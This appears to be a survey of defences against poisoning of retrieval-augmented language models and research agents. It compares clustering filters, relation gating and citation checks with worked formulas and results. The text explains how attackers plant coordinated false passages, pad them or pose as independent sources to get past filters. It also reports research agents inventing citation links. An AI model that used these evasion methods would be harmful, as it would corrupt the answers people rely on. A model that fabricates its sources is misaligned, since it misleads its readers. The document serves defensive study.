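An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them all support the same answer, so they resemble each other more than genuine pages do. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, first clusters the retrieved passages by similarity and removes those that are too alike. It then compares the remaining passages with what the model learned in training.

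Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, describe a filter that relies on clustering alone. It works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five. Drop any passage that nearly duplicates a higher-ranked one (a cosine similarity of at least 0.98).
2. Convert each passage into a vector of length 1 and measure the distance to its nearest neighbor. Sort these distances, find the largest gap between two consecutive values, and set the threshold θ at the middle of that gap. If θ is above 0.702, set it to 0 so that no clusters form.
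3. Treat each passage as its own cluster. Repeatedly merge the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, and stop when that distance exceeds θ.
4. Give each cluster of three or more passages a suspicion score, and delete the cluster with the highest score.

The score is

S = r × log(n + 1) / (σ + ε),

where r is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's average vector, n is the number of passages, σ is their average distance from that vector, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A large, tight cluster close to the question therefore scores highest.

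In one of the paper's examples, the question asks what title the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote. Five poisoned passages give the wrong answer, "World's Best Defender". The ten nearest-neighbor distances, in ascending order, are 0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362, 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800 and 0.951. The largest gap is between 0.362 and 0.611, so θ is 0.486. The five poisoned passages merge into one cluster and the others stay separate. The filter deletes the cluster, and the model gives the right answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper".

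The table shows results for two of the six models, with five poisoned passages per question. The tests used Google queries (Natural Questions), questions that require several facts (HotpotQA) and Bing queries (MS MARCO).

| Model and questions | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GuardRAG | Correct, no filter | Correct, GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 40% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
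| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 30% | 8% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, MS MARCO | 23% | 2% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B, Natural Questions | 80% | 2% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 77% | 6% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B, MS MARCO | 87% | 8% | 23% | 80% |

GuardRAG removed 3% to 10% of the honest passages in these tests. With the filter on and no attack, accuracy was 90%, but Jiao and colleagues don't report accuracy with the filter off, so the loss in ordinary use is unknown. Each question took 7.7 seconds on two graphics cards, and they don't report the time without a defense either. The clustering itself probably takes little time, since it needs no extra calls to the answering model. Kumar and Sahaym timed TrustRAG's first stage at 125 milliseconds per question and RAGDefender, another clustering filter, at 19 milliseconds.

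Jiao and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. Splitting the five passages into groups of three and two hardly helped the attacker, who succeeded 6% of the time. An attacker who used feedback from the filter to choose less similar passages succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% without the filter.

### Too few poisoned pages, or too many honest ones

GuardRAG's clustering can't remove one or two poisoned pages, because it deletes only clusters of three or more. If three honest pages form a cluster, it deletes those and leaves the poisoned page. Allowing clusters of two would catch more attacks but would also remove many pairs of honest pages. This is a serious gap, since one false document changed more than half of the research reports in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

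GuardRAG's filter measures similarity, so it can't distinguish honest pages that agree from coordinated false pages. It also has no minimum suspicion score, so it deletes the top-scoring cluster even when there is no attack. In a clean test, clustering removed an average of 0.8 of the ten passages per question. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, it removed 3.6, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

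GuardRAG can also put poisoned and clean passages in the same cluster. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, five poisoned passages named Montgomery County and four clean ones named Lehigh County. The passages were otherwise so similar that all nine formed a single cluster. GuardRAG deleted them and left the model with only an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably from memory, but a research agent would have had no source to cite.

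*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes the opposite, that most pages are honest and the poisoned ones are outliers. Its filter runs the question through a separate language encoder, first alone and then with each page, and records the shift each page causes in the encoder's internal activations. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the shifts, and a minority of extreme values can't move it far. The filter discards pages that are far from this point or from their nearest neighbors and passes on at most half of the original pages.

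With one poisoned page among ten, the filter cut attack success from 32–61% to 3–11% across three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and three sets of questions. Accuracy without poisoned pages fell by up to 15 points, and the time per question rose from about 0.5 to 1 second. With four or more poisoned pages, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter removes every poisoned page under certain conditions, including a majority of unpoisoned pages and a clear separation between them and the poisoned ones, which an attacker may be able to prevent.

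GuardRAG and RAGSentinel therefore fail in opposite situations, and a developer doesn't know in advance how many poisoned pages a search will return. RAGSentinel would also tend to discard a single correct page surrounded by copies of a false or outdated claim.

The system in *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 50 passages, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. It then removes any passage whose opening words closely repeat the question. As an optional third check, it has a model answer from memory and removes passages that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a genuine update.

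On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack succeeded 67% of the time without a defence, 33% with clustering alone, 4% with only the check for a repeated question, and 3% with both. When the attacker reworded the question, success rose to 32%. Adding the memory check cut that to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The memory check can't help with events after the model's training. On ten such questions, it returned no judgement and left every passage in place.

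Clustering also needs enough retrieved passages to work. When Munir and colleagues retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

### Ranking pages and choosing a threshold

A check for repeated questions works so well because PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question at the start of every poisoned passage. Kumar and Sahaym looked at 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used passages containing the question. They then measured how much filters depend on the question by deleting it from the released passages and changing nothing else. Without it, 93% of the passages still appeared in the search results.

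| Filter | Poisoned passages missed, question included | Missed, question deleted | Honest passages removed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% and 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% and 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% and 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% and 15.3% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's own filter | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.0% and 1.4% |
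| Search for the question's wording | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% and 2.3% |

Although the method in the last row isn't a real defence, it missed fewer of the original poisoned passages than most real defences did. RAGuard, which compares the predictability of a passage's two halves and checks the passage's similarity to the question, lost most of its effectiveness when the question was removed.

TrustRAG held up better because it looks for similar passages, and PoisonedRAG plants five per question. But its success on the original passages is partly misleading. When Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the top five search results, nearly all of them were poisoned, and the filter left the model with no passages on 84 of 100 questions. On a collection of financial documents, their own version of TrustRAG removed 66.5% of the unpoisoned passages.

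Many filters give each page a suspicion score and remove pages above a threshold. Researchers often summarize the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned page scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the filter no longer catches anything. Suppose honest pages score between 0.01 and 0.05, poisoned pages score above 0.90, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.50. An attacker then changes the style of the poisoned pages, and their scores drop to between 0.10 and 0.20. AUROC is still 1 because every poisoned page scores higher than every honest one, but the filter now misses all the poisoned pages.

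Kumar and Sahaym found something similar with their own filter, a small neural network. It caught every poisoned passage in a medical collection where those passages were much shorter than the clean ones. When they padded the poisoned passages to normal length with scrambled words, the filter missed 98.6% of them, even though its AUROC was still 0.953. At a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%. The network had learned to flag short passages. When they retrained it without length information, it missed only 2.6%.

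A developer can set a new threshold from the scores of honest pages alone, without knowing what the attacker changed. When the padding was ordinary prose, this reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% but removed another 1.5% of honest passages. A new threshold can't help when the scores no longer separate poisoned passages from honest ones. After Kumar and Sahaym padded the medical passages and also removed the question, AUROC was 0.503, about equal to guessing, although only 18% of those passages still appeared in the search results.

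The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection, and most of the filters are the researchers' own versions of published designs. A different kind of model trained on the same features caught all the padded passages, so padding doesn't always defeat a filter that uses these features. More broadly, 12 of the 21 evaluations reported no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, so readers can't tell how many legitimate pages those defences removed.

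### When poisoned pages are rare

If 5 of 1,000 pages are poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 5% of clean pages (its false-positive rate) flags about 55 pages, of which about 5 are poisoned. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the flagged pages to be poisoned.

Tests rarely show this because they contain so many poisoned pages. In GuardRAG's main test, half of the ten retrieved passages were poisoned. With that mix, about 95% of the pages the same filter flagged would be poisoned.

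The harm from losing 50 pages depends on what information the agent loses with them. If errors are independent, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate has a 40% chance of removing at least one of ten honest pages. The loss does little harm when the remaining pages contain the same facts, but the removed page could be the only notice that a certificate has been withdrawn.

Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule to take such costs into account. If missing a poisoned page is ρ times as costly as removing an honest one, the filter should remove a page when its probability of being poisoned is at least

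1 / (1 + ρ).

The threshold for removing a page is 50% if keeping a poisoned page (a miss) is as harmful as removing a clean one (a false alarm), and about 5% if a miss is 20 times as harmful. This rule works only if the estimated probabilities are accurate for the pages the filter sees in use. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their filter on a set in which 34% of the pages were poisoned. If only 0.5% were poisoned in use, a page that the filter rated 90% likely to be poisoned would have only about an 8% chance of being poisoned. The filter should then keep that page unless a miss is at least about 12 times as harmful as a false alarm.

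In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, thresholds based on different penalties for errors led to the same decisions, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. Such a test can't show which threshold would be best against a less obvious attack.

### The 2025 benchmark and later tests

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues compared seven defences against 13 attacks. Seven of the attacks were designed to produce a particular false answer, two of them by planting instructions. The table shows the range of results across those seven attacks on Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages.

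| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% |
| Rewording the user's question | 60–96% | 0–27% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | 0–34% |
| Filter on the length of embedding vectors | 50–97% | 0–34% |
| AstuteRAG (reconciles pages with the model's own knowledge) | 33–69% | 23–48% |
| InstructRAG (has the model explain which pages help) | 36–62% | 37–57% |
| RobustRAG (answers from each page separately, then combines) | 23–31% | 39–46% |
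| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% |

TrustRAG was clearly the best defence, but it lowered accuracy from 99% to 82% in the test of another attack, Phantom. Phantom never got its passages into the search results, so this was effectively a test without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also reduced attack success without a filter, by adding more correct passages to the collection. The success rate of PoisonedRAG's simpler attack fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% when they added even more. The rate for the most persistent attack fell from 88% to 50%, and then to 20%. A developer who controls the collection can do this without discarding anything, but needs to know which passages are correct.

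The 2026 studies tested harder cases. Quan and colleagues found that attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 8% to 24% of the time when one of ten pages was poisoned. This rate is higher than in the benchmark, as expected when there is no group of poisoned pages to find, but the answering models also differed. GuardRAG, TRIS and RAGSentinel have all been tested against adaptive attackers, but the tests were limited. RAGSentinel's attackers knew how it worked but had no access to its encoder, and Munir and colleagues tested TRIS only against attackers who knew its general design.

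These tests retrieve passages once per question from a fixed collection. A research agent might instead run 20 searches and read ten pages from each. A filter with a 5% false-positive rate would then remove about ten honest pages, and a poisoned page would have 20 chances to get through.

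## Relation gating: admitting claims by how they relate to other evidence

Relation gating admits or rejects each claim on a page according to how it relates to other evidence, whereas a source filter accepts or rejects the whole page. With relation gating, an agent could discard a page's sentence about lead but keep the one about the water filter's price.

"Relation gating" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Researchers use other terms, such as "defended-claims gate" and "evidence-gated question answering", which appears in the title of *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026).

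### Four relations and a general procedure

| Relation | In the water-filter search | What a system needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | Two laboratories report that a jug removes no lead | The meaning of both claims |
| Contradicts | One page says the jug removes 99% of lead, another says it has no effect | The meaning of both claims |
| Replaces | A 2025 notice withdraws a 2023 certificate | The periods in which each applies |
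| Derives from | A shop's page repeats the manufacturer's press release | Where the text came from |

An NLI model can detect only the first two relations. It would probably label the withdrawal notice as contradicting the certificate and the shop's page as supporting the press release. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show that the certificate has lapsed or that the shop's page adds no evidence.

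Most systems of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the retrieved pages into claims and record where each came from.
2. Label pairs of claims that seem to be about the same thing.
3. Build a graph in which the claims are points and the relations are lines between them.
4. Choose a set of claims that mostly agree.
5. Answer from that set, decline to answer, or ignore the pages and answer from the model's own knowledge.

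Some systems compare whole pages, or the answers each page leads to, instead of single claims.

### How MIRAGE builds its graph and gate

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, apply this procedure to long answers such as biographies. Their system retrieves 20 passages, treats each sentence as a claim and keeps at most 120 of them. It compares two sentences only if they come from different passages and share at least 62% of the words in the shorter one. An NLI model then estimates the probability that one sentence entails or contradicts the other, and the system computes two weights:

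support = max(0, 2 × p(entails) − 1)

contradiction = p(contradicts)

The larger weight decides the label, and these formulas favor contradiction. If the NLI model gives a pair a 60% chance of entailment and a 30% chance of contradiction, the weights are 0.2 and 0.3, and MIRAGE treats the pair as contradictory.

The system also searches for opposing evidence. It takes the eight highest-ranked claims, adds words such as "myth" and "correction" to each, and retrieves up to three more passages per claim. It then penalizes any claim that these passages contradict.

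Each claim then gets a score of

s = ln(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × r,

where n is the number of claims that support it, trust is a fixed rating of its domain (0.2 for forums, 0.9 for Wikipedia) and r is its passage's retrieval score, scaled so that the top passage has 1. The first supporting claim adds 0.69, while moving from the least to the most trusted domain adds only 0.35, so agreement counts for more than reputation.

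The total for a set of claims is the sum of their scores, plus the support weights between them, minus the contradiction weights. Finding the set with the highest total would take too long, so MIRAGE removes claims one at a time as long as this raises the total.

The gate then checks that at most 98% of the relations among the remaining claims are contradictions and that the claims come from at least two domains. If both conditions hold, the model answers from those claims alone. Otherwise, it receives no retrieved text and answers from its own knowledge.

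### MIRAGE on clean and polluted evidence

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite passages in four ways:

- changing one fact, such as moving the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva
- contradicting a key statement, such as dating the United Nations Charter to 1950 instead of 1945
- misleading by selection or emphasis
- inventing details, such as a false nickname for a sailing trophy

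The third category is less distinct than it sounds. Its published example, about the hacker Kevin Mitnick, leaves out information but also shortens his prison term from five years to three. The test therefore gives limited evidence about pages that mislead only by omission.

The table shows factuality scores out of 100, averaged over four sets of questions. Each score combines the number and share of an answer's claims that a separate web search supports. "Plain" means ordinary retrieval without a defence.

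| Model | No retrieval | Clean: plain, MIRAGE | Half polluted: plain, MIRAGE | All polluted: plain, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3, 87.6 | 53.9, 83.4 | 39.9, 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7, 83.6 | 54.4, 80.5 | 37.7, 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6, 76.4 | 41.7, 71.9 | 25.1, 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2, 84.1 | 45.1, 74.9 | 32.7, 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1, 78.5 | 46.6, 75.0 | 30.9, 71.4 |

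When every passage was polluted, the gate blocked every question, so the last column measures how well the models answered from memory. Those scores are slightly higher than with no retrieval because the fallback prompt also includes instructions to avoid speculation and state uncertainty. The gate let through 87.2% of questions with clean evidence and 48.6% of those with half-polluted evidence, so about half the answers in the half-polluted test also came from memory.

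This fallback works only for subjects the model knows. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9 on one set of general questions and 59.0 on biographies. With fully polluted evidence, MIRAGE scored 88.9 on the general questions and 61.9 on the biographies, where clean retrieval would have given 84.5.

The test also favored the method because GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, so two false versions of a fact would often disagree with each other as well as with the truth. An attacker would make the false versions agree, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may rate coordinated misinformation as trustworthy when it is repeated across sources.

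On fully polluted evidence, the requirement for two domains mattered most. Removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it to 74.2. It isn't obvious why rewritten passages should come from fewer domains than the originals. They may have lost their web addresses, since the rewriting prompt forbade addresses and MIRAGE assigns every passage without one to a single "unknown" domain. If so, the requirement may be less effective against a real attacker, whose pages would have addresses.

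MIRAGE needs only one call to the answering model per question, which cost less than $0.0005 with GPT-4o-mini. It also ran an average of 55 to 128 comparisons between claims on a local NLI model, plus up to 24 for the opposing evidence. The word-overlap rule kept these numbers low by skipping about 96% of the possible pairs, but it can miss a contradiction phrased in different words. The NLI model matched human labels on 91% of 150 checked pairs, but identified only 71% of those that humans had labeled unsupported.

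### Showing the relations to the model

*EG-RAG* (Hong, Moon and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar graph but doesn't use it to block anything. It picks the few sentences most relevant to the question and at least one from each document, then labels every pair as supporting, contradictory or neutral. It weights each relation by the NLI model's confidence and by the relevance of the two sentences. It then groups sentences linked by the same relation into clusters and writes these into the language model's prompt.

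With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 31.9% to 67.2% on documents that contradict each other, and from 72.7% to 78.4% on questions that require several documents. On a mixture of ambiguous, false and irrelevant documents, it rose from 12.0% to 31.1%. MADAM-RAG, in which a separate agent argues for each document, scored slightly higher on that mixture, at 32.6%. Hong and colleagues didn't test EG-RAG against an attacker.

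An example from EG-RAG shows the difficulty with replacement. On the question of when astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet, two sentences give 2006 and a third states that Pluto had long been known as the ninth planet. EG-RAG labels the third as contradicting the others, though all three are true. The label does no harm here because the question is about the change itself, but a system that removed contradictory claims could discard a correct statement about the past.

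A system can also avoid choosing between conflicting passages. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts the support from each passage into a probability distribution and carries unresolved disagreement forward as uncertainty.

### The largest group of pages that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares pages by the answers they lead to. The model first answers the question from each page alone, and the system drops pages with nothing relevant. An NLI model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and passes only that group to the model. If two groups are the same size, it picks the one with higher-ranked pages, because attackers find it harder to reach the top of the search results.

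Twenty pages can form about a million possible groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds. For longer lists, the system answers from 20 small random samples of pages and applies the same method to the samples.

Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a poisoned page in the chosen group shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that at most one fifth of the pages are poisoned and that the NLI model makes few mistakes. Let m be the number of honest pages, ε₁ the chance that the NLI model wrongly finds a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest and a poisoned answer. The proof requires

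ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

where μ is a constant below 1/2, δ is between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. With ten pages, two of them poisoned, ε₁ has to be below 6.25% even with the most generous choice of μ, and ε₂ then has to be below about 14%. With 50 pages, ten of them poisoned, ε₁ has to be below 1.25%. The guarantee needs a large number of pages, but each added page makes the first condition harder to meet. The NLI model in the tests labels about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures include other kinds of mistakes, so they aren't directly comparable with ε₁ and ε₂, but they suggest that the conditions are demanding.

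If the NLI model made no mistakes and the honest pages all agreed with each other, the chosen group would contain exactly the honest pages whenever they were a majority. The honest pages don't all agree when some of them are out of date.

RobustRAG, an earlier defence, answers from each page separately, then combines the answers by a majority vote over keywords or next-word probabilities. Its guarantee covers a limited number of poisoned pages, and *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that it assumes honest passages outnumber malicious ones. When Eletter and colleagues polluted half the passages, GPT-4o-mini scored lower with RobustRAG than with no defence on three of four question sets.

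Voting over keywords, as RobustRAG does, also loses much of a long answer. In Shen and colleagues' tests without an attack, biographies written by GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 with ordinary retrieval, 80.1 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

A related approach draws many combinations of retrieved texts, uses the geometry of their embeddings to find a stable group, and merges that group into one representation. It guarantees a limit on how much poisoned texts can affect the result, but even a limited effect can change an answer when the honest evidence is evenly balanced.

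### A minimum cut with a memory of earlier answers

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, choose pages by weighing costs. As in ReliabilityRAG, the model answers from each page separately and an NLI model compares the answers. For page i, Sᵢ is the cost of discarding it, which is high if its answer agrees with other well-supported answers and the page ranks near the top. Fᵢ is the cost of keeping it, which is high if it contradicts well-supported answers. Keeping one page and discarding another that agrees with it costs Mᵢⱼ, the strength of their agreement. The system minimizes

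(sum of S over discarded pages) + (sum of F over kept pages) + (sum of M over separated pairs).

This is a minimum-cut problem. It resembles a network of pipes of different widths that connect the pages to each other, to a "keep" end and to a "discard" end. The task is to separate the two ends by cutting the smallest total width of pipe. Standard algorithms solve this exactly, but the solution is only as good as the widths assigned to the pipes, and these still favor pages that agree. Three pages that repeat a false claim would support each other here too.

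Chen and colleagues compared the defences using DeepSeek as the answering model and 50 retrieved pages. The table shows the results when the poisoned content came first among the pages, for ordinary news questions and for questions whose answers change over time.

| Defence | News: correct without attack | News: correct, attack success | Changing answers: correct without attack | Changing answers: correct, attack success |
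|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 44%, 53% | 71% | 26%, 53% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 67%, 20% | 68% | 45%, 34% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 75% | 64%, 19% | 71% | 54%, 28% |
| RADAR | 75% | 71%, 7% | 74% | 64%, 18% |

The comparison on changing answers favors RADAR, because the other defences received every page from earlier dates as well, including outdated ones.

RADAR itself keeps only its previous answer, which it treats as an extra page. If π is its earlier confidence in that answer and L is the answer's average agreement with the new pages, its updated confidence is

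πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)).

If the earlier confidence in an answer was 0.8, an average agreement of 0.3 lowers it to 0.63, and an agreement of 0.1 lowers it to 0.31. The old answer is therefore kept when a few new pages disagree but replaced when most do. This roughly handles outdated facts without knowing when they expired, but it can't distinguish a real change from many false pages.

Another test suggests that the exact relations matter less than the design implies, at least against a single bad page. When Chen and colleagues replaced half of the NLI model's outputs with random ones, the success rate of an injected instruction in the top page rose only from 11% to 18%, compared with 74% with no defence. Answering from each page separately may provide much of the protection, since one bad page can then corrupt only one answer. An adaptive attacker who wrote ambiguous answers ("A or B")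 to hide the contradiction raised the attack success rate by at most three percentage points.

### When a model notices a contradiction and repeats the false claim

EG-RAG relies on the model to respond sensibly to the contradictions it detects. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Cordon-MAS*. Without a defence, DeepSeek-Chat endorsed a planted claim on 34% of questions from two sets. When told to check the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and say "I don't know" if in doubt, it still endorsed the claim on 24%, even though its reasoning had identified contradictions. Yu and colleagues call this the monitoring-control gap, and the research agents that Zhu and colleagues tested showed a similar gap.

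The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The model also answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions, and 82% and 24% add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both. Having the model first classify the documents as safe or dangerous, in a separate call, lowered endorsement to 10%.

Yu and colleagues argue that a prompt can't fully solve the problem, because a model has to process a suspicious passage in order to judge it, and that processing affects what it writes next. They present this as an informal explanation, not a proof. Their system therefore never shows the retrieved text to the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four agents:

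1. The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short structured claims. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes Coltsfoot, supports, sleep.
2. The auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects risky ones.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The synthesizer writes the answer from the certified claims alone.

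The auditor scores each claim as

R = I × (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects a claim if R is above 0.65 and certifies it if R is at most 0.45. The formula targets claims that have a large influence and little support.

Breaking text into claims removes confident wording and borrowed authority, but it could also remove honest hedges, as the memory products Kwon tested did. A false claim that passes the audit also reaches the synthesizer in the same form as a true one.

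Across five sets of questions, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time with Cordon-MAS, 14.3% with RobustRAG, 26.0% with TrustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. But on a second sample of scientific claims, attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% on the first. Part of the protection came from the extractor, which produced claims from only 28% of the poisoned documents. A better extractor might pass more false claims to the auditor.

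Without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions. Multiplying the share it answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives its overall accuracy on the three sets with both figures:

| Questions | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall | Correct with ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| Google queries | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |
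| Bing queries | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |

The system's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. It lost about two fifths of the correct answers on Google queries but gained some on scientific claims. It did worst on questions that require facts from several documents, answering only 40%, because the extractor reads each document separately and misses conclusions that depend on combining two.

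Refusals can also make a defence look better at detecting falsehoods than it is. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a three-layer defence for an assistant on UK building regulations. Some attack success rates fell to zero, but the thesis attributes this to refusals and filtering by origin, not to recognizing false content. The assistant stored its documents as a graph, which gave attackers a second target. Planting false relations in the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, compared with 33 for ordinary poisoned passages.

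Cordon-MAS takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary retrieval and costs 2.8 times as much, because it makes three or four model calls in sequence. Removing the gate saves time, but in a separate test it raised attack success from 6% to 29%, and removing the auditor raised it to 41%. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) instead describes a design that lets the answering models read the raw text and takes a vote among models from several companies, in the hope that a false page won't mislead them all. Neither system has been tested against the attacks designed for the other.

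### Counting origins instead of pages

All of these defences treat agreement as evidence, so an attacker can try to fake it. Suppose an agent finds five pages about a filter jug. Three repeat a false claim from the manufacturer's press release that the jug removes lead. The other two report separate laboratory tests that found no effect. All five pages are on different commercial domains and rank equally, and the NLI model labels every pair correctly with full confidence.

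ReliabilityRAG would choose the three false pages because they are the largest group without a contradiction. In MIRAGE, leaving aside its search for opposing evidence, each false claim has two supporters and scores 1.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.65. Each true claim has one supporter and scores 1.24. With the support between claims added, the false group totals 7.95 and the true group 3.49. MIRAGE removes the true claims, and the gate then finds three domains and no contradictions.

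The auditor in Cordon-MAS makes the same mistake. Suppose every claim has an influence of 0.9. Two of the four other pages agree with each false claim, so its risk is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, just low enough to pass. Only one of the four agrees with each true claim, so its risk is 0.68, and the auditor rejects it.

If the system recognized that the three false pages derive from one press release and merged them, the outcome would reverse:

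| How the system counts the pages | MIRAGE total: false, true | Cordon-MAS risk: false, true | Claim admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate pages | 7.95, 3.49 | 0.45, 0.68 | False |
| Three copies merged into one | 0.55, 3.49 | 0.90, 0.45 | True |
| Three false pages that seem independent | 7.95, 3.49 | 0.45, 0.68 | False |

Calculating the odds leads to the same conclusion. Suppose again that the odds start even and each independent report shifts them by a factor of three. Three reports in favor and two against then give odds of 3 to 1 that the jug works. With one in favor and two against, the odds are 3 to 1 that it doesn't.

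None of the systems above merges copies in this way. MIRAGE counts domains, while the others count pages or documents. GuardRAG drops near-duplicate passages before it clusters the rest, but a rewritten press release could easily differ enough to be kept. A more thorough check could follow links and citations, compare publication dates, and look for unusual details or errors that several pages share. But it would also merge some independent reports by mistake, since two laboratories that use the same standard test may describe their results in almost the same words. If the system merged two such true reports as well as the copies of a false one, the vote would be tied at one each.

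A claim that replaces an earlier one needs different treatment. If the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, one genuine withdrawal notice outweighs any number of pages that repeat the original announcement. Cordon-MAS would tend to reject that notice because it strongly influences the answer and no other source supports it. A system that recorded when the certificate stopped applying could admit the notice and set the announcements aside.

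In the last row of the table, the attacker gives each false page its own invented laboratory, test date and wording. This leaves no shared source to find, so merging copies doesn't help. Such pages already mislead agents somewhat more often than bare assertions do. Yu and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which several planted documents supported each other's claims. The auditor passed 70.3% of those claims, and the attack got through all the checks on 63.3% of questions. They conclude that a defence against this kind of attack needs information from outside the retrieved documents, such as signed documents or a verified database. When they let the auditor use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible, the attack's success rate on scientific claims fell from 46.9% to 26.5%.

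## False citations and the checks that catch them

Filters and relation gates act on the pages an agent reads, while citation checks examine the report it writes. These checks test whether a cited source exists, supports the claim, or was actually used to produce the answer. A report on water filters, for example, might cite a laboratory test that nobody ran, cite a real test that measured chlorine to support a claim about lead, or take a false claim from the manufacturer's page and credit it to the laboratory.

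### Invented links and dead links

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work, page or ruling that does not exist. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited rulings that ChatGPT had made up. An agent that searches the web can still produce a URL that never existed, even though it has real ones to copy.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. They requested each page and, if it failed to load, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. A failed link with an archived copy was once real, but one with no copy from any date probably never existed. The table shows six of the ten systems.

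| System | Links per question | Invented | Dead | All failed links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |

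The average report from the Gemini research agent therefore contained about 15 invented links, compared with one or two in the average report from OpenAI's agent. Across all ten systems, 3% to 13% of links were invented and 5% to 18% failed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Rao and colleagues report that the two research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's research agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight simpler systems, so long research doesn't have to produce a higher share of invented links.

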